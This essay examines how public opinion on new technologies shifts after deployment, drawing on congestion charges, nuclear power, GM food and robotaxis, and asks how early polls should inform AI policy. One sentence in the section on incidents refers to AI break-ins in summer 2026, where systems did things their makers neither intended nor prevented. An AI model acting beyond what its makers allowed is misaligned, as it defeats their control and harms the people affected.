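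The evidence on congestion charging comes from ruling out other causes. Hess and Börjesson built a statistical model that gave each respondent in Gothenburg a score based on their general attitudes and how often they expected to pay. The model also estimated thresholds, the scores at which people switch from "probably no" to "undecided" and so on up to "certainly yes". After the charge began, attitudes had about the same effect as before, but all four thresholds had dropped by between 0.6 and 0.8, enough to roughly double a person's odds of giving a more favourable answer. Hess and Börjesson attribute the drop to acceptance of the status quo. However, anything else that affected everyone in the city that year, such as more favourable news coverage, would also have lowered the thresholds.

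Stockholm fits the status quo explanation well, because opinion improved just as much among people who never paid the charge. The American rule that children must have the MMR vaccine before starting school does not fit, because it had been in force for decades when support fell from 82% to 69%.

People may also find that a policy is better than they had feared. Studies of bar workers before and after smoking bans allow this explanation to be compared with rationalisation. In Scotland, *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers* found that 71% of workers over 30 expected the ban to hurt business, while only 23% thought afterwards that it had. Among Irish bar workers, *Before and after study of bar workers' perceptions* found that agreement that the ban was needed to protect workers' health rose from about three-quarters to over 90%. But more also agreed afterwards that fewer people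 would visit bars and that smokers would smoke more at home. People who were only rationalising would be unlikely to become more critical on those two points, so some had probably learned from what they saw at work.

### Benefit, choice and trust

A visible personal benefit is the most obvious reason people change their minds, and it fits IVF well. A healthy baby is easy to see, and even in 1978 most people sympathised with couples who could not have children. This explanation doesn't fit Stockholm, where support for the congestion charge more than tripled among people who thought it had not reduced congestion.

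Public support for a technology can fall more because people see less benefit in it than because they see more risk. *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework* (Bearth and Siegrist, 2022) reviews research on European opinion after Fukushima and reports that this happened with nuclear power. German politicians had promised that renewable energy could replace the reactors quickly, cleanly and cheaply, so there seemed to be little point in accepting the risk. In Japan, Kitada found that people still thought nuclear power as useful as before, yet opposition rose much further than in most of Europe.

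People also mind a risk less when they can refuse it. The German vaccine panel shows this best, because far more people were willing to be vaccinated voluntarily than under compulsion. Live facial recognition also fits this pattern, as pedestrians can hardly avoid it and support in London has slipped.

Opinion can improve even when people aren't free to refuse a technology, as it did in Stockholm, where drivers had to pay to enter the centre during the day on weekdays. Freedom to refuse isn't sufficient either. Anyone can decline to use a chatbot, yet Americans have become more concerned about AI. Perhaps they are thinking of the parts they can't decline, such as an employer replacing them with AI or a data centre being built nearby.

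Trust in the operator helps explain who supports a technology. Bearth and Siegrist describe trust as a shortcut that lets people with no time to study a risk judge whoever manages it instead. Across groups of Londoners, support for facial recognition follows trust in the Met fairly closely. But a fall in trust explains only a point or two of the seven-point drop in support over the last year.

Stockholm's voters judged the charge separately from the politicians behind it, whom they voted out on the same day they approved the charge. Bearth and Siegrist also warn against assuming that public trust can only decline, partly because officials who fear losing it may change their decisions before any trust has been lost. They suggest this partly explains why Angela Merkel's government turned against nuclear power shortly before elections in Germany.

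### After an incident

Some accidents that kill nobody alarm the public for years, while some deadly hazards cause little concern. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed a framework to explain this in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. It treats news of an accident as a signal that passes through "stations", such as scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends. Each station filters and interprets the news, then passes on a changed version. The public's response to what it receives then affects sales, regulation and other industries.

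The signal gets stronger when coverage is heavy, experts contradict each other, reports are dramatic, or the subject already carries strong images, such as a mushroom cloud. It can also get weaker. Kasperson and colleagues give smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon gas in houses as examples of serious risks that worried people too little.

A cheese recall illustrates the wider effects. After finding bacteria in its Vacherin Mont d'Or, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of it. Rival French producers were pleased until worldwide sales of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than a quarter.

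The framework also includes signal value, which is how much an event seems to reveal about future danger. A train crash that kills many has little signal value because people understand trains. A small accident in a reactor or genetics laboratory has a lot if people conclude that the managers don't understand what they are running.

Japan after Fukushima fits the framework, since much of the change in opinion came months after the accident, once the press had examined the industry's failings. Britain's calm reaction may fit too. Studies that Bearth and Siegrist summarise found that French and British media treated the accident mainly as the result of a tsunami, while German and Swiss media asked what it meant for reactors at home. But American newspapers also presented it as an isolated natural disaster, and American support still fell.

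The AI break-ins of summer 2026 should have had very high signal value, because the systems were unfamiliar and did things their makers had neither intended nor prevented. Yet the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same in late September as in February. San Francisco also fits poorly, since support for robotaxis was 23 points higher less than two years after the Cruise crash.

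A framework that can accommodate both alarm and calm may not predict either. *The social amplification of risk framework*, a later review by Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), discusses this criticism of their framework. Some critics say that it can't be tested and is useful only for describing events afterwards. Others reply that it can help organise evidence without predicting anything. The review describes a study of the American opioid crisis in which researchers found the framework helpful for arranging the history but not for predicting where officials would respond badly.

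### Party cues

People who haven't thought much about a subject can take their opinion from the politicians they already support. Kasperson and colleagues expected this when a risk becomes a campaign issue. Partisans then become more extreme and recruit others, and people interpret later information to suit their side.

The American MMR vaccine requirement is the clearest example of opinion dividing by party, because nearly all of the fall in support was among Republicans. Trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collapsed among Democrats within a year of a change of administration, which shows how fast party cues can work. Americans also seem to be dividing by party over the speed of AI development, on which the parties differed little until recently.

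Nuclear power is an exception to the partisan split, because American support for new plants has grown in both parties since 2020. In Stockholm, support for the congestion charge also rose across the whole city, although areas that voted for the centre-right were more hostile to it. Party cues therefore seem better at explaining why two groups move apart than why a whole population changes its mind. They are also hard to predict, since nobody asking about a vaccine in 1975 could have known which party would later turn against requiring it.

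### Are moral objections more stable?

An early poll that distinguished moral objections from performance objections would be much more useful if moral objections last longer, and psychologists have some evidence that they do. *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* (Luttrell and Togans, 2020) followed people's attitudes to 19 topics in five studies and found that attitudes changed less when people thought of them as part of their core moral beliefs. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (2021), a review article, adds that people who hold an attitude as a moral conviction are comparatively hard for authorities or friends to influence, so they should be less likely to go along with the status quo.

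Researchers studying Twitter posts about COVID-19 vaccines found nearly the opposite. According to Carnegie Mellon University, people who used moral language changed their position more often than others. The exceptions were people who wrote about protecting others or standing by their group. Both findings may be right, because arguing in moral terms online differs from telling a researcher that a view is part of one's morality.

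Related research concerns protected values, which people refuse to trade for anything else, especially money. *Protected Values* (1997) suggests that they express absolute rules about actions, such as a rule against destroying an ancient forest, that apply whatever the consequences. These refusals are less firm than they sound. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked people to think of counterexamples to their own protected values, and some of the values became less absolute. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* tested the claim that people with protected values ignore how much good or harm is at stake. The claim held when the question was asked one way, but when it was asked another way, these people paid more attention to the amounts than others did.

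The result was similar for police facial recognition. Most people who said live scanning is never acceptable accepted it for murder. So some of the moral opposition in any early poll will probably disappear when the questions become more specific, before the technology has changed anything.

In the other cases, some moral objections were stable and others were not. In 1978, 40% of American women disapproved of destroying spare embryos, and in 2024, 43% of all Americans did, though the questions differed. The objection to IVF itself faded over the same period. Opposition to compulsory vaccination in Germany, which is close to a moral objection, rose by 14 points in about six months and then fell by 11.

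Performance objections can last for decades. Most American opponents of nuclear power have worried about safety, and a majority of the public opposed new plants from the early 1980s until well into this century. The objection outlasted improvements in the safety record because people can't easily check a reactor's safety for themselves, and each major accident gave them a new reason to doubt it.

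Public attitudes can change even when individuals keep theirs. Luttrell and Togans measured whether the same people kept their attitudes. Someone can object to IVF for life, and the objection can still become rare because the next generation never adopts it. This kind of replacement could account for up to half of the rise in support in the American figures. Moral objections could therefore be the most stable kind in a panel study and still become less common over fifty years of polls.

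How much people have thought about a subject may matter as much as whether their objection is moral. *Temporal stability of public acceptability of novel and established energy technologies* cites an experiment in which people rated six versions of carbon capture twice, twelve minutes apart. The correlation between their two sets of answers averaged only 0.35, although some had read new information in between. Hess and Börjesson, writing about road pricing, say that few people have strong moral feelings about economic efficiency. This is perhaps why opinion of Stockholm's road charge changed so quickly.

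### Genetically modified food

All seven technologies are still in use, and in several cases opinion eventually recovered or improved. This could make such shifts look more common than they are. Genetically modified (GM) food is a useful counterexample, because many Europeans stayed opposed after it reached their shops.

In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling tomato paste made from genetically modified (GM) tomatoes. It carried a clear label, cost less than ordinary paste and sold well. GM soya from the United States arrived the same year, mostly without labels. By the end of the decade newspapers and campaigners had turned against GM food, and supermarkets removed it from their own-brand products. EU governments stopped approving new GM crops for several years.

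In the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, support for GM food fell in most member states between 1996 and 1999, recovered a little by 2002 and then declined again. In 2010, fourteen years after the tomato paste went on sale, 23% of Europeans agreed that the development of GM food should be encouraged and 61% disagreed.

More recent surveys suggest GM food may worry Europeans less than it did. In a 2010 Eurobarometer on food risks, about two-thirds of Europeans were worried about it, while in 2019, 27% named it among their main concerns about food. But the 2010 survey asked about each risk in turn, and the 2019 survey had people choose a few from a list, so it's unclear how much of the fall is real.

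Research on media coverage suggests why the opposition lasted. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes a study by Frewer, Miles and Marsh of a burst of publicity about the risks of GM food. People saw more risk during the coverage, and this effect faded as the coverage did. They also saw less benefit, and this lasted at least a year. Similarly, members of the Dutch panel gradually came to think less of nuclear power's benefits after Chernobyl. GM food offered consumers little benefit to begin with, since the crops mainly helped farmers and the cheaper paste was no longer sold.

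Europe is an imperfect test of how experience changes attitudes, because opposition removed most GM products from the market. Many Europeans have never knowingly eaten GM food, so their answers still measure something close to acceptability. The United States is a better test. Americans have eaten food with modified ingredients since the 1990s, and Scott, Inbar and Rozin still found 64% of them opposed to it some twenty years later. Most of those opponents had probably eaten it that week, but few would have noticed, so they had no experience that could reassure them. The same is true of Londoners scanned by police cameras without their knowledge.

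### Technologies that leave no later poll

Pollsters seldom keep asking about a technology after a government or company has dropped it, so there are no later figures for Edinburgh and Manchester, which gave up their planned congestion charges. Support rose in nearly every city that kept its charge, which is not very surprising, because the cities where opinion stayed hostile, such as Lyon, were the most likely to drop it.

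In a made-up example, ten cities each introduce a charge with 35% support. Support rises to 60% in six of them and falls to 20% in the other four, where the council scraps the charge. Five years later, a researcher finds polls only from the six cities that kept the charge and reports an average gain of 25 points. The actual average gain across all ten cities is 9 points, because six gains of 25 and four losses of 15 add up to 90.

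Incidents can have the same effect within a single case, as when Cruise's robotaxis disappeared from San Francisco before the 2025 poll.

Some of the selection works in the other direction, because pollsters ask about subjects people are arguing over and have little reason to keep measuring opinion of a technology that everyone accepted within a year. Gallup did not ask whether IVF was morally acceptable until 2024, after a court ruling had made it controversial again. A technology that caused only a brief worry would be unlikely to have the two comparable polls needed for a row in the table.

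## How early polls can be used in AI policy

Campaigners, companies and politicians rarely wait for the kind of evidence Stockholm had before its vote. When a rule comes up for decision, they quote whatever poll exists, often one they paid for.

### Polls for and against the same rule

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Within four weeks, three organisations with a stake in this moratorium had polled voters.

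Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, led a coalition against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% of 1,022 voters opposed the ban. It also reports that 81% agreed that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", a statement few people would disagree with. The group's founder, James Steyer, concluded that Americans "hate" the ban.

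TechNet, a network of technology executives, asked 2,065 voters in its *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) to choose between a single national AI policy and 50 states making their own, "even if neither is exactly right". At first 71% chose the national policy. The pollsters then asked about the thousand AI bills before state legislatures, competition with China and the burden on start-ups. When they repeated the original question, 76% chose the national policy. TechNet's president, Linda Moore, cited the 76% when she urged Congress to pass the moratorium, which she said would give lawmakers time to write a national framework.

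But TechNet had not asked about the moratorium, which would have blocked state laws whether or not Congress ever wrote a national one. Neither of its answer options allowed for rules at both levels, which 73% of Common Sense Media's respondents wanted. TechNet's question also had no "don't know" option. When a similar question in the same survey included one, 22% chose it.

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank whose scholars had criticised the moratorium, put the question most plainly, asking people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported legislation to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". The institute and TechNet both polled again in November 2025, when Congress was considering a similar measure in the defence bill.

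| Sponsor | What voters judged | Mid-2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | One national policy or 50 state policies | 76% chose national | 75% chose national |
| Institute for Family Studies | Blocking state AI laws | 55% against, 18% for | 57% against, 19% for |

The figures come from TechNet and two Institute for Family Studies publications, *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* and its follow-up, *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025). Opinion barely moved in five months, so the two sides disagreed because they had asked different questions. A voter could, without contradiction, want one national law and oppose blocking state laws before that law exists.

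In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the state AI moratorium. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) quotes Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who took the vote as a sign of how unpopular the idea was with voters and state leaders. The polls can't show whether the senators were responding to voters or to state leaders.

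Three months later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. It released a poll of 2,000 US adults alongside the call. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe, and that 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone who did not pick the fastest option. About 31% picked neither that option nor a halt, and presumably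 many of them wanted a slower pace or had no view, so the 64% is the fairer figure to quote.

In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute has used its polling to argue against the government's retreat from binding rules. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers. In *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025) argued that products should be "safe before sale". Support for a regulator is some evidence that the public agrees, but it doesn't show how long people would wait for a product while the regulator checked it.

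### Forecast, consent and conditions

Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, gives two reasons to study what people think of AI. The public has a stake in the technology and should have a voice, and its views help to anticipate political conflict and consumer behaviour. People may therefore quote an early poll as a record of present consent or as a forecast of later acceptance. They can also use it as a list of conditions that the public wants met.

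A single poll is a weak forecast of later acceptance, because opinion in the seven cases moved a long way in both directions. Polls are a safer guide to political conflict over the next few months, because most voters will have little more experience with AI by then. The Washington Examiner made this kind of forecast in *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. Voters in battleground areas backed a federal AI agency and a government safety test, and the newspaper expected growing pressure on lawmakers. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, reported similar support days before the November elections.

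A poll is better evidence about present consent if the pollster describes the actual proposal, as the Institute for Family Studies did. Even then, it is better evidence that consent is missing than that people have given it. A patient can refuse an operation without understanding it, but must understand it to consent. The drawback of applying this standard to a whole population is that a badly informed majority could block something useful.

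Early polls look most promising for finding out what conditions people want placed on a technology, because people may want oversight and human control whether or not they come to like a product, as the survey of driverless-car riders suggested. That survey captured opinions at only one point in time, so the next table uses surveys that repeated a question.

| Survey | View | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
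| European Union | Robots require careful management | 91% (2012) | 89% (2014) |
| United Kingdom | Laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI | 62% (2022–23) | 72% (2024) |
| Local US officials | The government should regulate AI | 56% (2022) | 74% (2023) |
| Switzerland | Humans alone should make the decision | 18% (2022) | 26% (2023) |

The sources are, in order, Robohub, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) and *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025).

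The evidence that wishes for control are steadier than comfort is thin. Only the European figure held steady, and over the same two years the share of people comfortable with a robot assistant at work fell by 19 points in Slovakia and 11 in Finland. In Switzerland, the wish for human-only decisions rose by eight points, while the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. In Britain, concern about using AI to assess welfare claims rose from 44% to 59% as the demand for laws grew. The American officials were the only group whose support for regulation rose while most of their other views stayed the same. The evidence does suggest that wishes for control seldom weaken in the first years, which is still useful to legislators.

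All four comparisons cover about two years or less, and none follows people through long use. Respondents can also agree that robots need careful management without giving anything up. The European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports on a later survey in which 84% said AI at work needs careful management and more than 60% viewed robots and AI at work positively. Over decades, support for a rule can fall sharply, as it did among Republicans for the school vaccine requirement.

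The conditions also need to be specific. Baumann and colleagues distinguished between a human deciding alone, a human deciding with AI assistance, an AI deciding while a human can intervene, and an AI deciding alone. A legislator who knows only that people want "human oversight" can't tell which of the two middle arrangements they mean.

### Whose answer should count

If people oppose a technology before it arrives and approve of it five years later, policymakers have to decide which answer to respect.

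John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. By the same reasoning, polls taken after deployment deserve more weight than earlier ones, because someone who has taken fifty driverless taxis knows something that a person polled in 2018 did not.

The opposite view is that people must consent to a technology before it is deployed. In the fable, a fox who can't reach the grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used it in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form, without noticing, to fit what is available. The fox doesn't mind going without grapes, but that is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Similarly, if people approve of a technology because they can't avoid it, their approval is a poor reason for having imposed it.

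The studies of San Francisco's bottle ban and of Irish bar workers suggest that people both adapt to a policy once it is in force and learn from it.

Elster also suggested a way to tell the two apart. A preference that only makes the best of something unavoidable should change back when circumstances do, whereas one based on experience should last. Stockholm happened to run this test when it switched off its charge before the vote, and support was no lower than it had been during the trial. But the charge had been off for only a few weeks, and voters knew it might return.

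People's experience with a technology deserves more weight when they could have refused it or got rid of it. They must also be the people who bear its costs. Approval among robotaxi passengers, for example, is not evidence of how former taxi drivers now earn a living.

### Deciding before the effects are known

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a related problem. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission that, in the early days of motoring, worried most about the dust cars threw up from unsealed roads.

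Public opinion can influence a technology most before companies have built it, when poll respondents have the least idea of what they are judging. The early surveys on AI, for example, did not ask about anything like a chatbot.

Collingridge recommended choosing options whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct. By that standard, the ten-year moratorium was poorly designed, whatever people thought of it, because it would have kept states from acting on what they learned about AI until 2035.

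Some deployments can't be undone. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall the copies, and a hospital that hands over its patients' records to train a model can't take back what the model has learned from them. A poll five years later might find deep regret, but it would come too late to inform the decision.

In these cases, a forecast that people will get used to the technology shouldn't carry much weight. It may be wrong, and even if it is right, people will have adapted to something they could not reject. Majority opposition is therefore a stronger reason to wait than it would be for a congestion charge, which can be repealed. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, for example when patients die before a useful treatment arrives, but it at least leaves the public able to change its mind about the technology.

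The superintelligence campaign asks for a ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". It doesn't define buy-in, so a 55% majority in a badly worded poll could count. Anyone who wants to make public consent a condition should choose the poll question and the threshold before seeing the results.

### Methods that do better than a single poll

*Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, 2025) reports on a panel survey that happened to begin shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Danes answered questions about AI in healthcare in 2022, and 5,899 of them answered again in 2024. By then 1,195 had used ChatGPT.

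| Benefits of AI in healthcare outweigh the risks | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People who went on to use ChatGPT | 62% | 56% |
| People who did not | 35% | 29% |

A survey conducted only in 2024 would have found users 26 points more positive than non-users, and readers might have credited ChatGPT for the gap. The panel shows that the gap was just as wide before ChatGPT existed, so it reflects a selection effect.

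Isaksen and colleagues instead emphasise that, among people who were unsure in 2022, 29% of later users and 14% of non-users had become positive two years later. They think use helped the unsure make up their minds. It may have, but some of this difference would appear anyway, because people who give an untypical answer tend to drift back towards the usual view among people like them, and later users were usually positive. The panel also had an average age of 65, nearly half its members had diabetes, and only 14% of the people first invited had agreed to further contact.

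Early polls can ask people about AI policies under stated conditions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) showed respondents two proposed AI regulations side by side and asked which they preferred. The proposals differed in whether they would strengthen safety or innovation, whether government or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. By varying these features separately across many respondents, researchers can estimate how much each one changes support. Researchers can only test the features they include in the survey, and a safeguard is easier to promise there than to provide.

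The Ada Lovelace Institute used a simpler version, asking what would make people more comfortable with AI. After laws, the most popular answers it highlights were a procedure for appealing AI decisions (65%) and information about how a system reached a decision (61%).

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider a subject. A random sample answers a questionnaire, reads a briefing that people on different sides have checked, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and answers the questionnaire again. Electricity companies in Texas held several of these polls in the late 1990s, and the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about half to more than four-fifths. The companies later invested in wind power.

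Deliberation informs people about a technology but gives them no experience with it. Its results also show only what people think after spending a weekend on the subject. The rest of the public hasn't done that and may still object. Dutch research on carbon capture suggests that whoever writes the briefing has a lot of influence over the results.

In a staged trial with an end date, a city permits a service for a fixed time, and the service stops unless someone acts to renew the permit. In New York City, Waymo was testing eight cars with safety drivers on board. *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (Zipper, 2026) reports that the permit expired on 31 March 2026 and that the mayor showed no eagerness to revive it. The end date stopped the cars without anyone having to ban them. But the trial didn't help residents judge the service, because eight test cars in a city of eight million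 people gave hardly anyone any experience of it.

Trials suit services tied to a place. No city can switch off a chatbot for its residents and see whether they miss it.

Someone who expects the public to accept a technology over time can publish a forecast of how much support will grow and by when, so that others can check it. The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If support for a service passes 50% by 2028, a forecaster who gave that a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

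Jones argues for this using his daily poll on AI, saying that a regular public series lets people test theories against results. He also cites a discouraging example, in which over a hundred researchers used years of detailed data on children to predict outcomes such as school grades and did little better than a simple model. Opinion forecasts should also be compared with a simple model, such as one that predicts no change, which would have missed by an average of 18 points in the seven cases. However, scoring forecasts takes years, and distinguishing skill from luck requires many of them.

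### A city facing 60% opposition

Suppose a company asks a city council for permission to run driverless taxis, and a poll finds that 60% of residents are opposed, 30% are in favour and 10% are unsure. Opinion in New York City was similar in January 2026, when 45% of residents thought self-driving taxis should be illegal and 34% thought they should be legal, according to City & State's *New Yorkers not that interested in hailing a robotaxi* (2026). A month later, the state's governor withdrew a plan to allow the service elsewhere in the state, according to Bloomberg's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026).

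The council shouldn't treat the 60% opposition as final or assume that it will fade. It should first ask opponents to give their reasons in their own words, before showing them a list. Then it should describe the service to half of a new sample as the company proposes it, and to the other half with safeguards the council could impose, such as a power to suspend the service the same day, public reports of every crash, and a fund for taxi drivers who lose work. Finally, it should ask everyone about a twelve-month trial that ends automatically.

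If opposition stays near 60% both with the safeguards and for the trial, the council should refuse, or hold a vote before any car carries a passenger. If opposition to the trial is well under half, for example if 48% support it and 40% oppose it, the council has a reasonable case for going ahead.

Before the cars arrive, the council recruits a panel of 1,000 residents and a second panel of 1,000 people in a similar city without the service. A panel that size may include only a few taxi drivers, so the council surveys 200 of them separately, along with disabled residents. It asks both panels the same questions five times.

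| When | What the answers show |
|---|---|
| Two months before launch | The starting point |
| The week before launch | How much answers drift when nothing has happened |
| Three months in | Early complaints that the company could still fix |
| Eleven months in | The main comparison with the other city |
| Two months after the cars stop | Whether support lasts once the service has gone |

The last survey is Elster's test. If there is a serious crash, the council should repeat the questions soon afterwards and still run the scheduled surveys, because in the Dutch panel after Chernobyl, opinion first seemed to recover and then got worse.

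The council can work out in advance how large a change it could detect. If a quarter of each panel switches sides, the standard error of each city's net change is about 1.6 points (0.5 divided by the square root of 1,000). The standard error of the difference between the cities is about 2.2 points, which gives a margin of error of roughly 4.4 points. A gain five points larger than the other city's would only just stand out from chance.

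Before the launch, the council also publishes what it will do with the results.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The company breaks a safety condition | End the trial, whatever the polls show |
| More than half of residents want a permanent service, including after the cars have stopped | Grant a licence for a fixed number of years |
| Support is below half but has risen at least ten points more than in the other city, and most remaining opponents object to something fixable | Allow one more year, with that problem fixed |
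| Anything else | Let the permit lapse |

Suppose that after eleven months support has risen from 30% to 46% in the city with the service and from 30% to 35% in the comparison city. The service plausibly accounts for 11 points of the first city's gain, give or take four. Support is still below half, so the company doesn't get a licence yet. If most of the remaining opponents complain about blocked bus lanes, the company gets another year to keep its cars out of them. If they mostly object to drivers losing their livelihoods, better cars won't help, and the council has to compensate the drivers properly or let the permit lapse.

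The thresholds are political choices, and another council might reasonably want 60% support or a referendum. Fixing them in advance stops the council from picking whichever poll suits it at the end. The company could still offer cheap rides in the month before the main survey, so the permit should also fix the fares.
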